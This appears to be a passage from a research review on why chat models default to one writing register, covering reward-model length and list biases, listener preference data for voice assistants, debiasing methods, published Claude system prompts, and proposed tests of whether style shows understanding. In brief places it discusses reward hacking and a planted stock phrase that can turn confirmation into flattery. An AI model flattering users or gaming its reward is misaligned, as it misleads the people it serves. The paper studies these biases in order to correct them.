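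The researchers should also compare the size of the reward gap with the gap that the votes imply, to distinguish two kinds of error. In the passport example, the correct gaps were 1.4 for people who want steps and −2.2 for letter-writers. A reward model that adds a bonus of 0.5 to every list would give 1.9 and −1.7. One that is half as sensitive to the situation as it should be would move both gaps halfway towards their average, giving 0.5 and −1.3. Because reward models differ in scale, the researchers would first have to calibrate them on pairs with the same formatting and different content.

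If the gaps between the reward models' scores for lists and prose matched people's votes in every situation, that would show that the models tested don't overvalue lists. If people clearly preferred prose in letters and the reward models clearly scored it higher, but the chat model trained on those scores still used bullets there, the cause would have to be either how the model wrote before preference training or how that training was done.

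## What happens to style when the training data or the instructions change

If preference data cause the uniform register, different preference data should change it. Speech is the clearest test, because a listener can't see headings, bullets or bold type, and a bulleted list sounds like a series of fragments when read aloud.

### Judging the same answers by eye and by ear

In *Speechworthy Instruction-tuned Language Models* (2024), Cho, Jedema and colleagues first checked whether people judge an answer differently when they hear it rather than read it. GPT-4 answered 80 questions suited to a voice assistant, such as "How do I start running?" Raters scored the answers from 0 to 2 on six qualities, both as text and as synthetic speech.

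Answers scored about the same for relevance, helpfulness and correctness whether people read them or heard them. The score for length fell from 1.70 in text to 1.44 in speech, and the score for the amount of information fell from 1.72 to 1.59. Most of the lower scores came from listeners who found the answer too long or too full of information. The wording was identical, so the medium probably accounts for the difference. Readers' ratings would therefore have misrepresented what listeners wanted, which supports a premise of the view that people judge answers without knowing the situation.

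### Collecting 20,000 preferences from listeners

Cho and colleagues then built SpeechPref, a collection of about 20,000 pairs of answers with listeners' choices between them. A model can learn about speech from a pair only if one answer suits speech better than the other, so the researchers varied how the answers were produced. They combined three models, four system prompts and three randomness settings to get 36 kinds of answer, and used the answers people had written for the original question set as a 37th. Each pair contained two different kinds.

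The most detailed of the four prompts draws on advice for radio writers. Its instructions are to use simple words and sentences, without jargon or hyphenated adjectives, and never to use lists or parentheses. If a full answer needs many steps, the model should give the first three to five and ask whether the user is ready for more.

Raters heard the question and both answers without seeing the text, and could vote only after listening to everything. They knew the answers were meant for a voice assistant such as Siri or Alexa, and gave a short reason for each choice.

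The researchers used these preferences to train two open chat models, Falcon and OLMo, each with seven billion parameters. Direct preference optimisation and the two-stage method with a separate reward model worked about equally well. In the two-stage method, the versions with the highest reward sometimes produced broken text or stuck rigidly to one pattern of response, so the researchers also had to read sample answers before choosing a version. Training on listeners' preferences can evidently still settle on a single pattern.

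### What listeners preferred

In head-to-head tests, listeners preferred every adapted version to the original model. Wins exceeded losses by 13.5 to 56.7 percentage points, whether the researchers had changed the prompt, the training or both. When they combined direct preference optimisation with the detailed prompt and five example answers, listeners judged the result better than the original or tied with it in about three-quarters of comparisons. That measure is too generous, because an unchanged model would tie every time and score 100 percent.

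A more useful comparison is between the combination and the prompt and examples alone. The combination won by 19.2 points for OLMo and 10 points for Falcon, but each comparison covered only 60 pairs of answers, so chance could move the margin by about 20 points. The results are therefore weak evidence that training adds much to a good prompt.

The table shows the average number of words per answer and the average number of unpronounceable symbols, such as asterisks and brackets.

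| Version | OLMo: words | OLMo: symbols | Falcon: words | Falcon: symbols | GPT-4: words | GPT-4: symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 211 | 9.2 | 45 | 0.5 | 182 | 35.1 |
| Detailed prompt | 141 | 5.9 | 40 | 0.6 | 37 | 0.5 |
| Detailed prompt and examples | 109 | 3.3 | 48 | 0.4 | 40 | 0.3 |
| Preference training | 175 | 5.7 | 41 | 0.3 | – | – |
| Training, prompt and examples | 96 | 2.9 | 51 | 0.8 | – | – |

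Training alone shortened OLMo's answers by 17 percent, while the prompt with examples shortened them by almost half. GPT-4's answers became about 80 percent shorter and lost nearly all their symbols without any retraining, which shows that it could already write for speech but didn't do so by default.

The original OLMo and Falcon also had a system prompt that called each a "voice assistant". Despite this description of the situation, OLMo wrote long answers with unpronounceable symbols. Its style changed much more when the prompt listed the features that speech requires. Similarly, the reward models that Pitis and colleagues tested did better with explicit criteria than with scenarios.

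Listeners wanted more than short answers. Falcon's answers were already short, and its combined version wrote slightly longer ones that scored much better on a standard reading-ease formula. When asked for three animals that lay eggs, Falcon with the prompt and examples gave a numbered list, while the trained version named the three animals in a sentence.

In one respect, the new data and examples replaced one uniform style with another. The trained Falcon ended its answers about RV bathrooms, the appeal of whisky and the upkeep of a Japanese expressway with nearly the same offer of more information. Listeners often liked these follow-up questions, but the model sometimes asked one without answering the original question. It may have picked up the habit from its prompt, where four of the five example answers end with a similar offer.

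Cho and colleagues argue that training still makes the style more reliable. GPT-4, given the prompt and examples, produced lists or other unpronounceable content in 13.6 percent of its answers, compared with 1.2 percent for the trained Falcon. However, the trained Falcon's answers contained more symbols on average, 0.8 compared with 0.3 for GPT-4. Falcon already used few symbols before training.

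### Spoken Japanese and its cost in writing

*Speech-Worthy Alignment for Japanese SpeechLLMs via Direct Preference Optimization* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to Japanese, in which speech and writing differ sharply. Natural spoken Japanese needs polite verb forms, simpler sentences and sentence-ending particles that signal the speaker's intention.

Their model receives a spoken question and writes an answer for speech software to read aloud. They trained it on a translation of SpeechPref and on two other collections, for which a language model rather than a listener had scored the answers. The training combined direct preference optimisation with imitation of the preferred answers.

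An LLM judge then scored the model's answers from 1 to 5 on two tests. The written test has 36 tasks, scored on accuracy and instruction-following. On the spoken test, which uses 34 of the same tasks, a correct answer gets 3 points if it is in written style and at least 4 if it is in natural spoken Japanese. The last two columns of the table describe the answers to the spoken test.

| Version | Written test | Spoken test | Words per answer | Unpronounceable characters |
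|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.97 | 2.91 | 326 | 13.5% |
| Spoken-style prompt | – | 2.94 | 66 | 3.7% |
| Preference training | 3.78 | 2.97 | 302 | 12.7% |
| Training and prompt | – | 3.44 | 78 | 3.2% |

Training alone barely changed the model's style. The prompt alone cut the answers to a fifth of their length but raised the spoken score by only 0.03. The researchers suggest that the prompt by itself may make answers too short. The spoken score also mixes style with content, since an answer with a serious error gets 1 or 2 points however natural it sounds. Part of the rise to 3.44 may come from more complete answers rather than better spoken style.

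Training lowered the score on the written test by 0.19, or about seven points over 36 tasks, which could be due to chance. The loss was larger, 0.36, when the researchers retrained only the top four layers of the language model instead of selected parts of every layer. But they ran the written test without the spoken-style prompt, and without it the trained model had gained almost nothing in speech. They did not run the written test on the version that scored 3.44, so the study doesn't show how much a real gain in spoken style would lower the written score.

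A voice app may be able to avoid that drawback. The trained model wrote 302 words per answer without the prompt and 78 with it, so a developer could add the prompt only when software will read the answer aloud. Someone other than the model would still have to recognise when that is the case.

### Fitting the length bias and removing it

Developers can change how a reward model learns from existing preferences instead of collecting new ones. Most methods for removing length bias assume that each extra word raises the reward by the same amount. *A Long Way to Go* tested one such method, which subtracts a fixed amount per word.

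A length penalty that grows at a constant rate can misjudge answers if the reward model's length bias doesn't grow at a constant rate too. Suppose, with invented figures, that a reward model adds one undeserved point over the first 100 tokens of an answer and nothing after that. If developers subtract 0.5 points per 100 tokens, a 100-token answer still scores half a point too high, and a 400-token answer scores a full point too low.

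Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, therefore estimate the shape of the bias first. Their method has three steps:

1. Train an ordinary reward model, with whatever length bias it picks up.
2. Train a small second model to predict the reward from the answer's length alone. Because it receives nothing else, its predictions form a curve that relates length to reward.
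3. Continue training the reward model on the raters' choices, with a penalty for any correlation between its scores and the curve. Alternate with further training of the small model, so that the curve stays up to date.

The third step minimises

−log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)) + |correlation of r with the fitted curve|

where r is the reward and σ is the logistic function. The first term keeps the reward model faithful to the raters, and the second makes its scores less dependent on length.

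The fitted curve rose steeply up to about 100 tokens, then flattened and in some cases fell slightly. Some of the steep rise may be justified, since very short answers are often incomplete. The method can't separate the justified rise from the bias, because the small model receives only the length.

To test the effect on a chat model, the researchers took 8,000 pairs of answers and had each reward model choose the better answer in each pair. They trained a copy of the same starting model on each set of labels. The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-7B. The first two columns of figures show how often each reward model agreed with the original label, and the last shows how often GPT-4 preferred the trained model to the starting model, after adjusting for length.

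| Reward model | Agreement when the preferred answer is longer | Agreement when it is shorter | Chat model's answer length, tokens | Adjusted win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80.7% | 56.9% | 254 | 58.6% |
| Fixed penalty per token | 79.8% | 59.0% | 227 | 57.7% |
| Reward in two parts | 78.6% | 59.5% | 244 | 58.9% |
| Fitted curve | 73.6% | 65.7% | 174 | 62.2% |

The ordinary reward model agreed with the labels 70.1 percent of the time overall, and the one with the fitted curve 69.8 percent. Despite this nearly equal accuracy, training with the fitted curve led to answers that were 31 percent shorter. A second base model, Gemma2-9B, showed a similar drop, from 267 to 189 tokens. A reward model's accuracy on preference data is therefore a poor guide to the style that training with it will produce.

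### Causal regularisation

*Beyond Reward Hacking* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) starts from a definition of an unbiased reward model, which would give an answer the same reward if only its length changed. The paper calls this counterfactual invariance.

Nobody can easily turn a 100-word answer into a 50-word answer that is otherwise identical, so the researchers settle for a weaker condition. If length doesn't affect the reward, then short and long answers should have the same distribution of rewards. They sort the answers into groups by length and add a penalty for each pair of groups whose rewards differ:

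ordinary reward-model loss + λ × sum of the differences between groups

Here λ sets the strength of the penalty. The measure of difference is maximum mean discrepancy, which Nieth and colleagues used to compare human and model texts. Under the researchers' assumptions, an unbiased reward model has to meet this condition, but a biased one might meet it too, so the penalty narrows the possibilities without guaranteeing an unbiased model.

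A second version applies the penalty separately to preferred and rejected answers. This matters if better answers tend to be longer for good reasons. Suppose preferred answers average 200 words and rejected ones 150. A reward model that correctly scores the preferred answers higher will also score long answers higher on average, and the first version penalises it for that. The second version compares preferred answers only with one another, so it doesn't penalise the model for the difference in length between the two groups.

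In the plots of the length results for Llama 3 8B, chat models trained with either version generally did better than those trained with a fixed length penalty. As λ rose, the reward model also ranked shorter answers higher.

In another experiment, the researchers planted a stock phrase in the training data. The preferred answer began with "Yes, you are right." in 80 percent of pairs, and the rejected answer did so in the other 20 percent. They then sampled 50 answers to each test prompt. With an ordinary reward model, all 50 contained the phrase for 92.7 percent of the prompts. The first version of the penalty lowered that share to 62.6 percent and the second to 19.8 percent.

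### Removing a bias and learning when a feature fits

Both methods make the reward depend less on length across the data as a whole, but they don't teach the reward model when length is useful. The same limit applies to lists. In an earlier example, a good judge scored a list 0.3 points higher than prose in a bug report and 0.3 points lower in a letter. Suppose a reward model scores lists 0.4 points higher in both. Removing its average preference for lists brings both gaps to zero. The reward model then neither rewards nor penalises lists in letters, so training on its scores wouldn't teach a chat model that already uses them there to stop.

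Zero may also be the wrong target for the average preference for lists. If 80 percent of requests are bug reports, even the good judge favours lists by 0.18 points on average. Subtracting 0.18 everywhere would leave a preference of 0.12 for bug reports and −0.48 for letters, which undervalues lists where they help. Zhao and colleagues concede a similar point about length, because people often like detailed answers and sometimes ask for them.

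The experiment with the stock phrase has the same weakness. In its prompts, the user always offers the correct answer but expresses doubt, so "Yes, you are right" is true, and many people would want to hear it. A penalty on the phrase applies to both confirmation and flattery. Likewise, after Bharadwaj and colleagues retrained reward models against structure, those models chose structured answers less often than people did.

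Reversed pairs like those of Pitis and colleagues can teach a reward model when a feature fits. Zhao and colleagues mention another approach, ALBM, which adjusts the correction to each request by analysing the prompt and reweighting the reward. SpeechPref alone can't teach a reward model when a feature fits, because all its questions and judgements concern a voice assistant.

### Anthropic's instructions to Claude

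Companies can also change a model's style through the system prompt, without retraining. Anthropic publishes the main prompts for its Claude apps, and its rules on lists have loosened over the past year. According to its *System prompts*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 had instructions in October 2025 to avoid lists in casual or emotional conversation unless the user asked for one. The same rule applied to reports, documents and explanations, where many readers would probably welcome some structure.

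*What We Can Learn from Claude's Fable 5.1 System Prompt* (Breunig, 2026) compares two later versions. Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, could use lists if the user asked for them or if they were "essential for clarity", but still had to write reports and explanations in prose. In the September prompt for Fable 5.1, Anthropic dropped the rule about reports and required only that lists "help with clarity".

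In the full September prompt, published in *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), Anthropic also tells Claude to use no formatting in friendly, personal or emotional chats, because formatting makes the conversation more formal and professional. This is a rule about register, since it connects a situation with a feature and gives the reason. However, it covers people's own chats with Claude and doesn't mention letters that Claude drafts for them to send. Elsewhere, Anthropic asks Claude to balance a dense, comprehensive answer against the reader's need to scan it quickly, so it evidently thinks many users scan.

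Breunig complains that Fable 5 and Opus 5 "write in bulleted lists while actively avoiding bullets", packing curt points into dense paragraphs, and attributes this partly to a prompt that discouraged bullets without explaining why. This is one reader's impression, but it is plausible, because a model can avoid bullets by deleting the line breaks without adding words to connect the points.

More recent rules cover wording as well as layout. In Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), the prompts of 30 October and 9 November call for plain writing, "the way a knowledgeable person would talk". They tell Claude to avoid asides between em dashes, the "not X, but Y" construction and stock phrases such as "worth noting". They also ban the words "genuinely", "honestly" and "straightforward". The Fable 5.1 prompt includes this ban, but the Fable 5 prompt did not. Breunig considers the ban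 a quick fix for a habit that was either hard to train out or discovered too late. If so, the prompts are indirect evidence of how the models write without them.

Willison (2026), in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, notes that in September Anthropic also added a request for brief, focused answers that give only a high-level summary unless the user asks for depth. Willison also found that the published prompt is incomplete. Fable 5.1 described rules for ending a conversation that aren't in it, and attributed them to extra instructions for particular tools and features. Any rules for voice mode could be in these unpublished instructions.

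Neither Breunig nor Willison counted lists before and after these changes. Researchers could do so fairly easily by giving one model the June rule, the September rule or no rule, and asking it for letters, reports and casual replies. They could run this test through Anthropic's API, because the company wrote in 2025 that updates to its app prompts do not apply there. Freeburg's instruction to write only in prose removed all Markdown from the essays of eleven of twelve models, which suggests that a direct rule about layout would have a large effect.

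Anthropic also uses written principles in training. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) says that it plays a crucial role in training and directly shapes Claude's behaviour. Its effect on style is harder to measure than a system prompt's, because outsiders can't retrain Claude without it.

### What a successful repair shows about the cause

New preference data made OLMo's answers shorter and easier to speak, so preference data can influence register. That doesn't prove that the original data caused the fault, because a fix can work without reversing the cause. The detailed prompt, which included radio advice, changed OLMo's style even more, but that doesn't mean OLMo was verbose because its original training lacked such advice.

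SpeechPref also changed several things at once. Its labels came from listeners, its questions suited speech, and many of its answers came from prompts that asked for a spoken style. To separate these influences, researchers could have readers judge the same 20,000 pairs and train a second copy of OLMo on their choices. If that copy improved as much for listeners as the first, the main benefit would have come from the questions and answers rather than from judging them by ear.

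The relabelling experiment by Zhao and colleagues is stronger evidence about cause. They kept the starting model and the pairs of answers the same and changed only the labels, so the labels must explain why one chat model wrote 254 tokens per answer and another 174. A length-biased reward model can therefore make a chat model wordier, but they didn't measure how much of the wordiness of commercial models comes from that source. They also didn't test lists or compare registers.

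GPT-4 could not have switched so readily to short, speakable answers when prompted if its training before the preference stage had left it with only one register. The habit could still form before preference training if that earlier training gives a model many registers and makes one of them the default. Zhang and colleagues' filtering experiment fits this view, since the chat model's use of lists grew even with a reward model that had no measurable preference for them.

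In their stock-phrase experiment, Wang and colleagues deliberately introduced part of the cause of the habit. They trained the starting model to imitate the preferred answers, most of which began with "Yes, you are right.", so it already tended to use the phrase before any reward model scored its answers. Changing the reward model, which is used at a later stage of training, then removed most of the habit.

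## Whether a fitting style shows that the model understood the user

People who ask a chat model for a letter usually say what it is about and who will read it, but rarely how formal it should be. If the letter still comes back in the right register, it seems natural to conclude that the model worked out the purpose and the reader, and chose its words to suit them. It seems just as natural to conclude that a model that puts bullet points in a letter of condolence did not understand what the letter was for.

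Dentella and colleagues define understanding as recovering the communicative intent behind an expression, and they call register variation "a proxy for communicative intent". Because ChatGPT-3.5's essays and encyclopaedia entries differed less from each other than people's did, they conclude that it can't identify the intentions and needs of the people it writes for.

Dentella and colleagues are more sceptical when a model succeeds. In one study they discuss, GPT-4 often passed for a human in conversation, but the person who wrote its prompt had already worked out what style the situation needed and told it to act like a young person who uses slang and makes spelling mistakes. They compare trying out prompts until one works with trying out statistical analyses until one gives the desired result.

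The prompts given to ChatGPT named the kind of text wanted, such as a "college essay" or a "Wikipedia article", so it only had to infer what such texts are like. Its poor results may therefore show that it couldn't reproduce a register, or didn't by default, rather than that it misunderstood the user.

### Purpose, audience and habit

The argument has respectable roots in the theory of language. In *Logic and Conversation*, the philosopher Grice (1975) proposed that people in a conversation expect each other to contribute what its accepted purpose requires at that point. He called this the Cooperative Principle and listed more specific maxims under it. The maxims of Manner, which concern how to say something, are to avoid obscurity and ambiguity, be brief and be orderly.

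Grice admits that he stated these maxims as if people talked only to exchange information efficiently, which is too narrow, because they also talk to influence one another. Taken alone, the maxims might favour the chat models' usual style, since a list under a heading is orderly. But nobody reads a letter of condolence to extract the facts quickly. A writer has to know the purpose of a text before deciding what manner suits it, which makes it plausible that a fitting style shows understanding.

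Grice also gives a reason to doubt that a fitting style shows understanding. One explanation for why people follow the maxims is that they learned to as children and never lost the habit. Grice finds this explanation dull but probably adequate. He would prefer to show that following the maxims is reasonable, but he isn't certain that anyone can. If habit is enough, people often write in a fitting style without working anything out at the time, and a model might do the same.

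The linguist Bell, in *Language style as audience design*, treats the audience as the main influence on a speaker's style. Bell's best example comes from New Zealand public radio, where the same newscasters read the news on two stations from the same studios. All four newscasters in the comparison used a more standard pronunciation of "t" between vowels on the station with the higher-status audience. The topic was also the same, so the difference in audience is the likely cause.

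Bell then asks whether speakers respond to who the listener is, how the listener talks in general, or how often the listener uses a particular sound. In an experiment that Bell describes, Thai speakers talked to two people who both spoke standard Thai, one ethnically Thai and the other ethnically Chinese. With the ethnically Chinese listener, they shifted towards Chinese-influenced vowels that this listener did not use. They were responding to an assumption about the person, so speakers can adjust their style without a sample of it to copy, and their assumption can be wrong.

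According to Bell, people who serve the public in short encounters use a house style designed for the typical client. In a study of three New York department stores, the linguist Labov was always the customer, but the sales staff's pronunciation varied with the store's usual clientele. A typical customer would have heard a style that suited them, but not because the sales assistant had judged what would suit them. A chat model's default style could fit many users in the same way.

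### Getting the style right without inferring anything

A model can match a register in at least three ways without working out what the user needs. It can continue in the style of a sample, which is why Nieth and colleagues gave their models descriptions instead of samples. It can associate a label such as "Wikipedia article" with a style. Or its default register may happen to be suitable.

The last possibility matters in *Moral Mazes in the Era of LLMs* (Nguyen, Fu and colleagues, 2026), a study of workplace email. In its game, the player is a personnel officer who has to solve delicate problems by email, such as refusing a valued new employee a private office. GPT-4o plays the recipients and decides whether each email succeeds. Among more than 600 emails, those by language models were nearly all formal and empathetic, while those by people varied much more.

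A formal, empathetic style suits most emails from a personnel officer, so using it there is weak evidence that a model understood the user. Suppose, with invented figures, that there is a 50 percent chance that a model infers the situation and a 50 percent chance that it always writes in this style. A model that infers the situation gets the register right 95 percent of the time, and a model with one style gets it right in 80 percent of such emails. A fitting email then raises the probability that the model infers the situation from 50 percent to only 0.95/(0.95 + 0.80), or 54 percent. If the task is an angry complaint, for which the fixed style is right 5 percent of the time, a fitting email raises that probability to 95 percent.

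The game also shows that a model can write in a suitable tone while understanding the problem poorly. GPT-4o's own emails passed only 22 percent of the time, about the same as people's 23.5 percent. But in the private-office scenario, GPT-4o's pass rate rose from 40 to nearly 100 percent when it rewrote emails that people had drafted. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that many human drafts had the right message in the wrong tone. If so, people had worked out what to say, and the model corrected the tone. These results depend on GPT-4o's judgments of which emails passed, and other judges sometimes disagreed.

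### Inferring the situation and writing the same way anyway

A style that doesn't fit also doesn't prove that the model misunderstood the user, because a model might identify the situation correctly and still write in its usual manner. To help separate these cases, we can check whether the model names the right register when asked and whether it uses that register without being asked.

| | Uses it unasked | Doesn't use it unasked |
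|---|---|---|
| **Names it when asked** | It may have inferred the situation and acted on it | It can infer the situation, but its habits prevail or it can't write in that register |
| **Can't name it when asked** | It copied a sample, its default happened to fit, or it has a skill it can't describe | It shows no sign of having inferred the situation |

Style alone shows whether a model belongs in the left column (good style) or the right (poor style), but not which row it belongs in. A model in the lower left cell may still have understood the user. Most people change how they speak when a stranger joins the conversation, and few could say exactly what they changed. The upper left cell isn't conclusive evidence of understanding, because a question about register may prompt the model to think about something it ignored while writing.

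A model may also fail to use a register because it can hardly write in it. Nguyen and colleagues told a Qwen 3 model to rewrite emails to score 1 out of 7 for both empathy and formality. The prompt stated the style, so the model had nothing to infer, but it failed until the researchers added blunt, informal emails by people as examples. The examples lowered the model's perplexity on such emails from 39 to 11, but it still predicted them much less well than the blunt emails it wrote itself, where its perplexity was about 2.4. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing among at each step.

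### Editing a text that already has the right style

Editing should be an easier test, because the user's draft already has a style that the model can keep by leaving the words alone. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* uses 86 essays on self-driving cars that university students wrote in 2021 as opinion pieces for a local newspaper. An expert commented on each draft and the student revised it. The researchers gave the same drafts and comments to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku, with different instructions about how much to change.

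| Change from the draft | Adjectives | Pronouns |
|---|---|---|
| General revision by models | +57 to +90% | −40 to −60% |
| Minimal edits by models | +40 to +87% | −31 to −56% |
| Revision by the students | usually under 5% either way | usually under 5% either way |

When asked to make only the necessary corrections, the models changed the grammar almost as much as they did in general revisions. Both kinds of edit moved the text away from a personal opinion piece and towards academic prose.

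The experts' comments don't explain this well. They covered claims and evidence as well as wording, so they may have seemed to call for more than minimal edits, but the students had the same comments. The models also changed the emotional vocabulary more when they edited without comments.

The paper concludes that language models can't infer and preserve what users prefer. Its results are better evidence that models fail to preserve preferences than that they fail to infer them. The instruction stated the preference and the draft supplied a sample of the style, so the models had little left to infer. They may have recognised the style of an opinion piece and rewritten it anyway. Nobody asked them to describe the draft's register, so the results don't show whether they belong in the upper or lower row of the table.

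One edit does look like a failure to understand the argument rather than the register. A student had written that the advantages of self-driving cars did not outweigh the drawbacks, so perhaps America wasn't ready for them. Asked to correct only the grammar, Claude Haiku wrote that the drawbacks did not outweigh the advantages, but still concluded that America wasn't ready, and dropped the "perhaps".

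Users' satisfaction is not a reliable sign that a model has kept their style. In a separate experiment in the same paper, people who had a language model write much of their essay said it was less creative and much less in their own voice, but they were about as satisfied with it as people who wrote without a model.

### Whether format corrections hold

Layout may be easier to control than grammar, since Freeburg's instruction to write only in prose removed nearly all the Markdown. In *ReFormBench*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether such formatting instructions still work when combined with other requirements.

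The researchers first had each of ten models answer 910 questions without formatting instructions, and recorded the features of each answer. They then gave the models 5,000 versions of the questions, each with three formatting instructions. An instruction counts as a correction if it forbids something the model did on its own, such as using bullets, or requires something it didn't do.

A model succeeds on a correction only if it follows that correction in every version of the question that includes it. If three versions forbid bullets and the model uses them in one, it fails. "Hold" therefore refers to consistency across different instructions, not over a long conversation. The table gives the success rates of five of the models, in percent, for single corrections and for sets of two or three.

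| Model | One correction | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 80 | 64 | 50 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 79 | 62 | 46 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 78 | 60 | 43 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 64 | 41 | 22 |
| Qwen3-235B | 55 | 31 | 16 |

These figures understate how reliably the models usually follow instructions, because Gao and colleagues discarded the easiest instructions and the scoring is strict. A model that follows a requirement 84 percent of the time, independently in each version, follows it in all four versions only 50 percent of the time.

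A comparison within one model, Qwen3.6-27B, gives a better idea of how much a model's habits keep it from following instructions. Given three requirements at once, it met 84.1 percent of those that went against its unprompted format and 87.3 percent of those that agreed with it. Given one requirement at a time, it met 86.8 and 91.3 percent. Going against the habit therefore lowered the rate by only three to five points, and most failures had other causes, such as requirements that were hard to meet regardless of habit.

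The comparison covers one model, and a single answer to each question is a rough measure of habit. Still, it suggests that a direct instruction can usually override a formatting habit. The editing study suggests that this is not true of grammar and vocabulary. In both cases, the researchers specified the style rather than leaving the model to infer it.

### Requests in which only the reader changes

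Studies that keep the question fixed and change the reader come closer to testing inference. In *ELI-Why* (2025), GPT-4's explanations varied systematically in length, complexity and word choice with the reader's stated level of education. When the prompt mentioned no reader, the explanations most resembled those written for elementary and high school pupils. *ELI-Why* warns that these differences don't show that an explanation suits its readers.

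*The Biased Oracle* (2025) illustrates that warning. GPT and Claude explained medical diagnoses to children in simpler language and adjusted their wording to patients' education, but their explanations were generally still harder to read than public health guidance recommends. The models may have overestimated what patients can follow, or estimated it correctly and still written too densely.

Finer distinctions between readers seem to be harder. *Explain Like I'm 5 or Whatever I Choose* (2026) had models explain research topics at five levels. When the readers ranged from a college student to a senior researcher, a measure of how much information GPT-5.1's text contained moved in the right direction only 32 percent of the time. With more distinct readers, from a child to an expert, the figure was 51 percent, about chance. Other measures of complexity also often moved in the wrong direction,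 though none of them measures whether a real reader could follow the text.

A reader can also reveal a need during the conversation. *Investigating Co-Constructive Behavior of Large Language Models in Explanation Dialogues* (2025) measured how complex a model's explanations were before and after people signalled that they hadn't understood. Complexity fell by about 15 percent for sleep and 14 percent for black holes, but rose by 38 percent for the board game Quarto. With only 14 dialogues, the rise could be due to chance. The paper points out that the model may have misjudged what the person understood, or judged it correctly and failed to simplify. These two possibilities correspond to the right-hand cells of the table.

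The results for social situations are also mixed. *Comparing human and LLM politeness strategies in free production* (2025) gave people and models the same scenarios. Where people built rapport, the models relied too much on negative politeness, such as hedges and apologies that avoid imposing on someone. Evaluators still preferred the models' replies, so departing from what people do isn't always a mistake. According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), leading models fell more than 40 percent short of native speakers in scenarios that call for taarof, the Persian system of ritual courtesy, and were direct in a Western way instead.

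### Asking models which style fits

Filling in the other half of the two-by-two table requires models that judge style rather than write it. Pitis and colleagues tested existing reward models and LLM judges, which were worse than people at choosing the answer that suited a described person and purpose, but those answers differed mostly in content.

*LoCar* (2026), a study of voice assistants for cars, is only about style. Korean verb endings mark how much respect a speaker shows, and the researchers had language models identify the level of politeness in an assistant's replies. The models' average agreement with people was 0.69, which rose to 0.94 when a program also checked the endings. Most of the models' errors came from confusing two neighbouring polite levels. The test measures whether a model can recognise a level, so a model could fail it and still correctly predict which level a driver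 would expect.

Nguyen and colleagues compared ten models as judges of the same workplace emails. Weaker models tended to prefer blunt emails, and stronger models tended to prefer more tactful ones. In the private-office scenario, for example, the weaker models preferred emails that reminded the new employee of the higher salary, which the researchers consider passive-aggressive. Stronger models' judgments were also more similar to one another, but that doesn't show that they match the judgments of people who receive such emails.

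In that game, GPT-4o also rejected 78 percent of the emails it had written itself. This looks like the upper right cell, where a model can recognise what a situation needs but doesn't provide it. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the judge had a list of criteria for each scenario and saw how the recipients reacted. Still, it shows that a model's writing can fail the standards the model applies as a judge, so a sound test has to measure both writing and judgement on the same requests.

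### A test with one request and several situations

Suppose the request is: "The water will be off on Thursday from nine to twelve. They should fill a jug beforehand and not run the washing machine. Write something to let them know." These facts stay the same while the situation changes.

| Situation | What a good writer might do |
|---|---|
| Ana upstairs, a friend since school, will see it on her phone | a casual sentence or two |
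| People from 60 flats will pass it in the lobby | a heading, the time in bold, a short list |
| The dentist on the ground floor complained in writing last time | full sentences, an apology, a reason |
| A neighbour who is nearly blind will play it back on an answering machine | short spoken sentences, with the time repeated |

The descriptions avoid words like "notice" and "letter" so the model can't just match a label to a style. The right-hand column is only a guess, and the human writers' messages should be the standard for what counts as fitting.

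Each model would get the request in four forms:

1. With no situation, to find out what its default style is.
2. With the situation but nothing about style.
3. With the situation and a description of the style, such as "one or two casual sentences, no list".
4. In a separate chat, with the situation and four messages by people, from which it picks the most suitable.

In the fourth form, the model chooses a message instead of naming the register, so it doesn't fail just because it lacks a linguist's vocabulary. This form needs a separate chat because choosing a message first could change how the model writes its own.

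The human writers would get the second form, word for word, and each would write for all four situations, to show how much one person's style changes from one situation to another. Their messages would also need checking for quality. In the email game, some of the variety in people's writing came from players who had become annoyed after failing repeatedly, and a model shouldn't be expected to match that.

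Readers would then see each message without greetings, names or sign-offs, and guess which of the four situations it was for. Random guesses would be right 25 percent of the time. Suppose, with invented figures, that readers correctly place 80 percent of the human messages, 45 percent of a model's messages when the prompt gives only the situation, and 75 percent when it also states the style. The human messages are then 55 points above chance. The model's are 20 points above chance without the stated style, or 36 percent of the human margin, and 50 points above with it, or 91 percent. Most of the model's shortfall would then come from not using the fitting register unasked, since it can write in these registers when told to. Readers should also say whether they would be happy to receive the message, because a caricature of a casual text is easy to place.

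One more variation would help separate inference from association. In it, Ana is still a friend, but the building's owners are in a legal dispute and her lawyer will also read the message. A careful writer would probably become more guarded, whereas a model that has only learned how people text their friends would stay casual. Bell cites a similar case from Persian, in which speakers use a more respectful form of "you" to a close friend when their boss is listening.

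With several dozen such requests, the main patterns would mean different things:

| Picks the fitting message | Fits with only the situation | Fits with the style stated | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | it infers the situation and acts on it |
| yes | no | yes | it can infer the situation, but its default style prevails |
| yes | no | no | it can't write in that register, or can't suppress its own |
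| no | no | yes | it doesn't infer what the situation calls for |
| no | yes | yes | it has learned an association, or a skill that doesn't extend to judging |

For the first and last rows, the variation with the lawyer matters most. If a model also adjusts to many such unexpected details, its style would be hard to explain by copied samples, labels or a lucky default. Such adjustments would be good evidence of understanding by Dentella and colleagues' definition. No test of style could persuade philosophers who hold that no system can get from the form of language to its meaning.

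For a model that fits the second row, poor style would be weak evidence of poor understanding. If it put bullets in a condolence letter, the user would be wrong to conclude that it had missed the point of the letter, and could probably fix the problem by asking for a few plain paragraphs.
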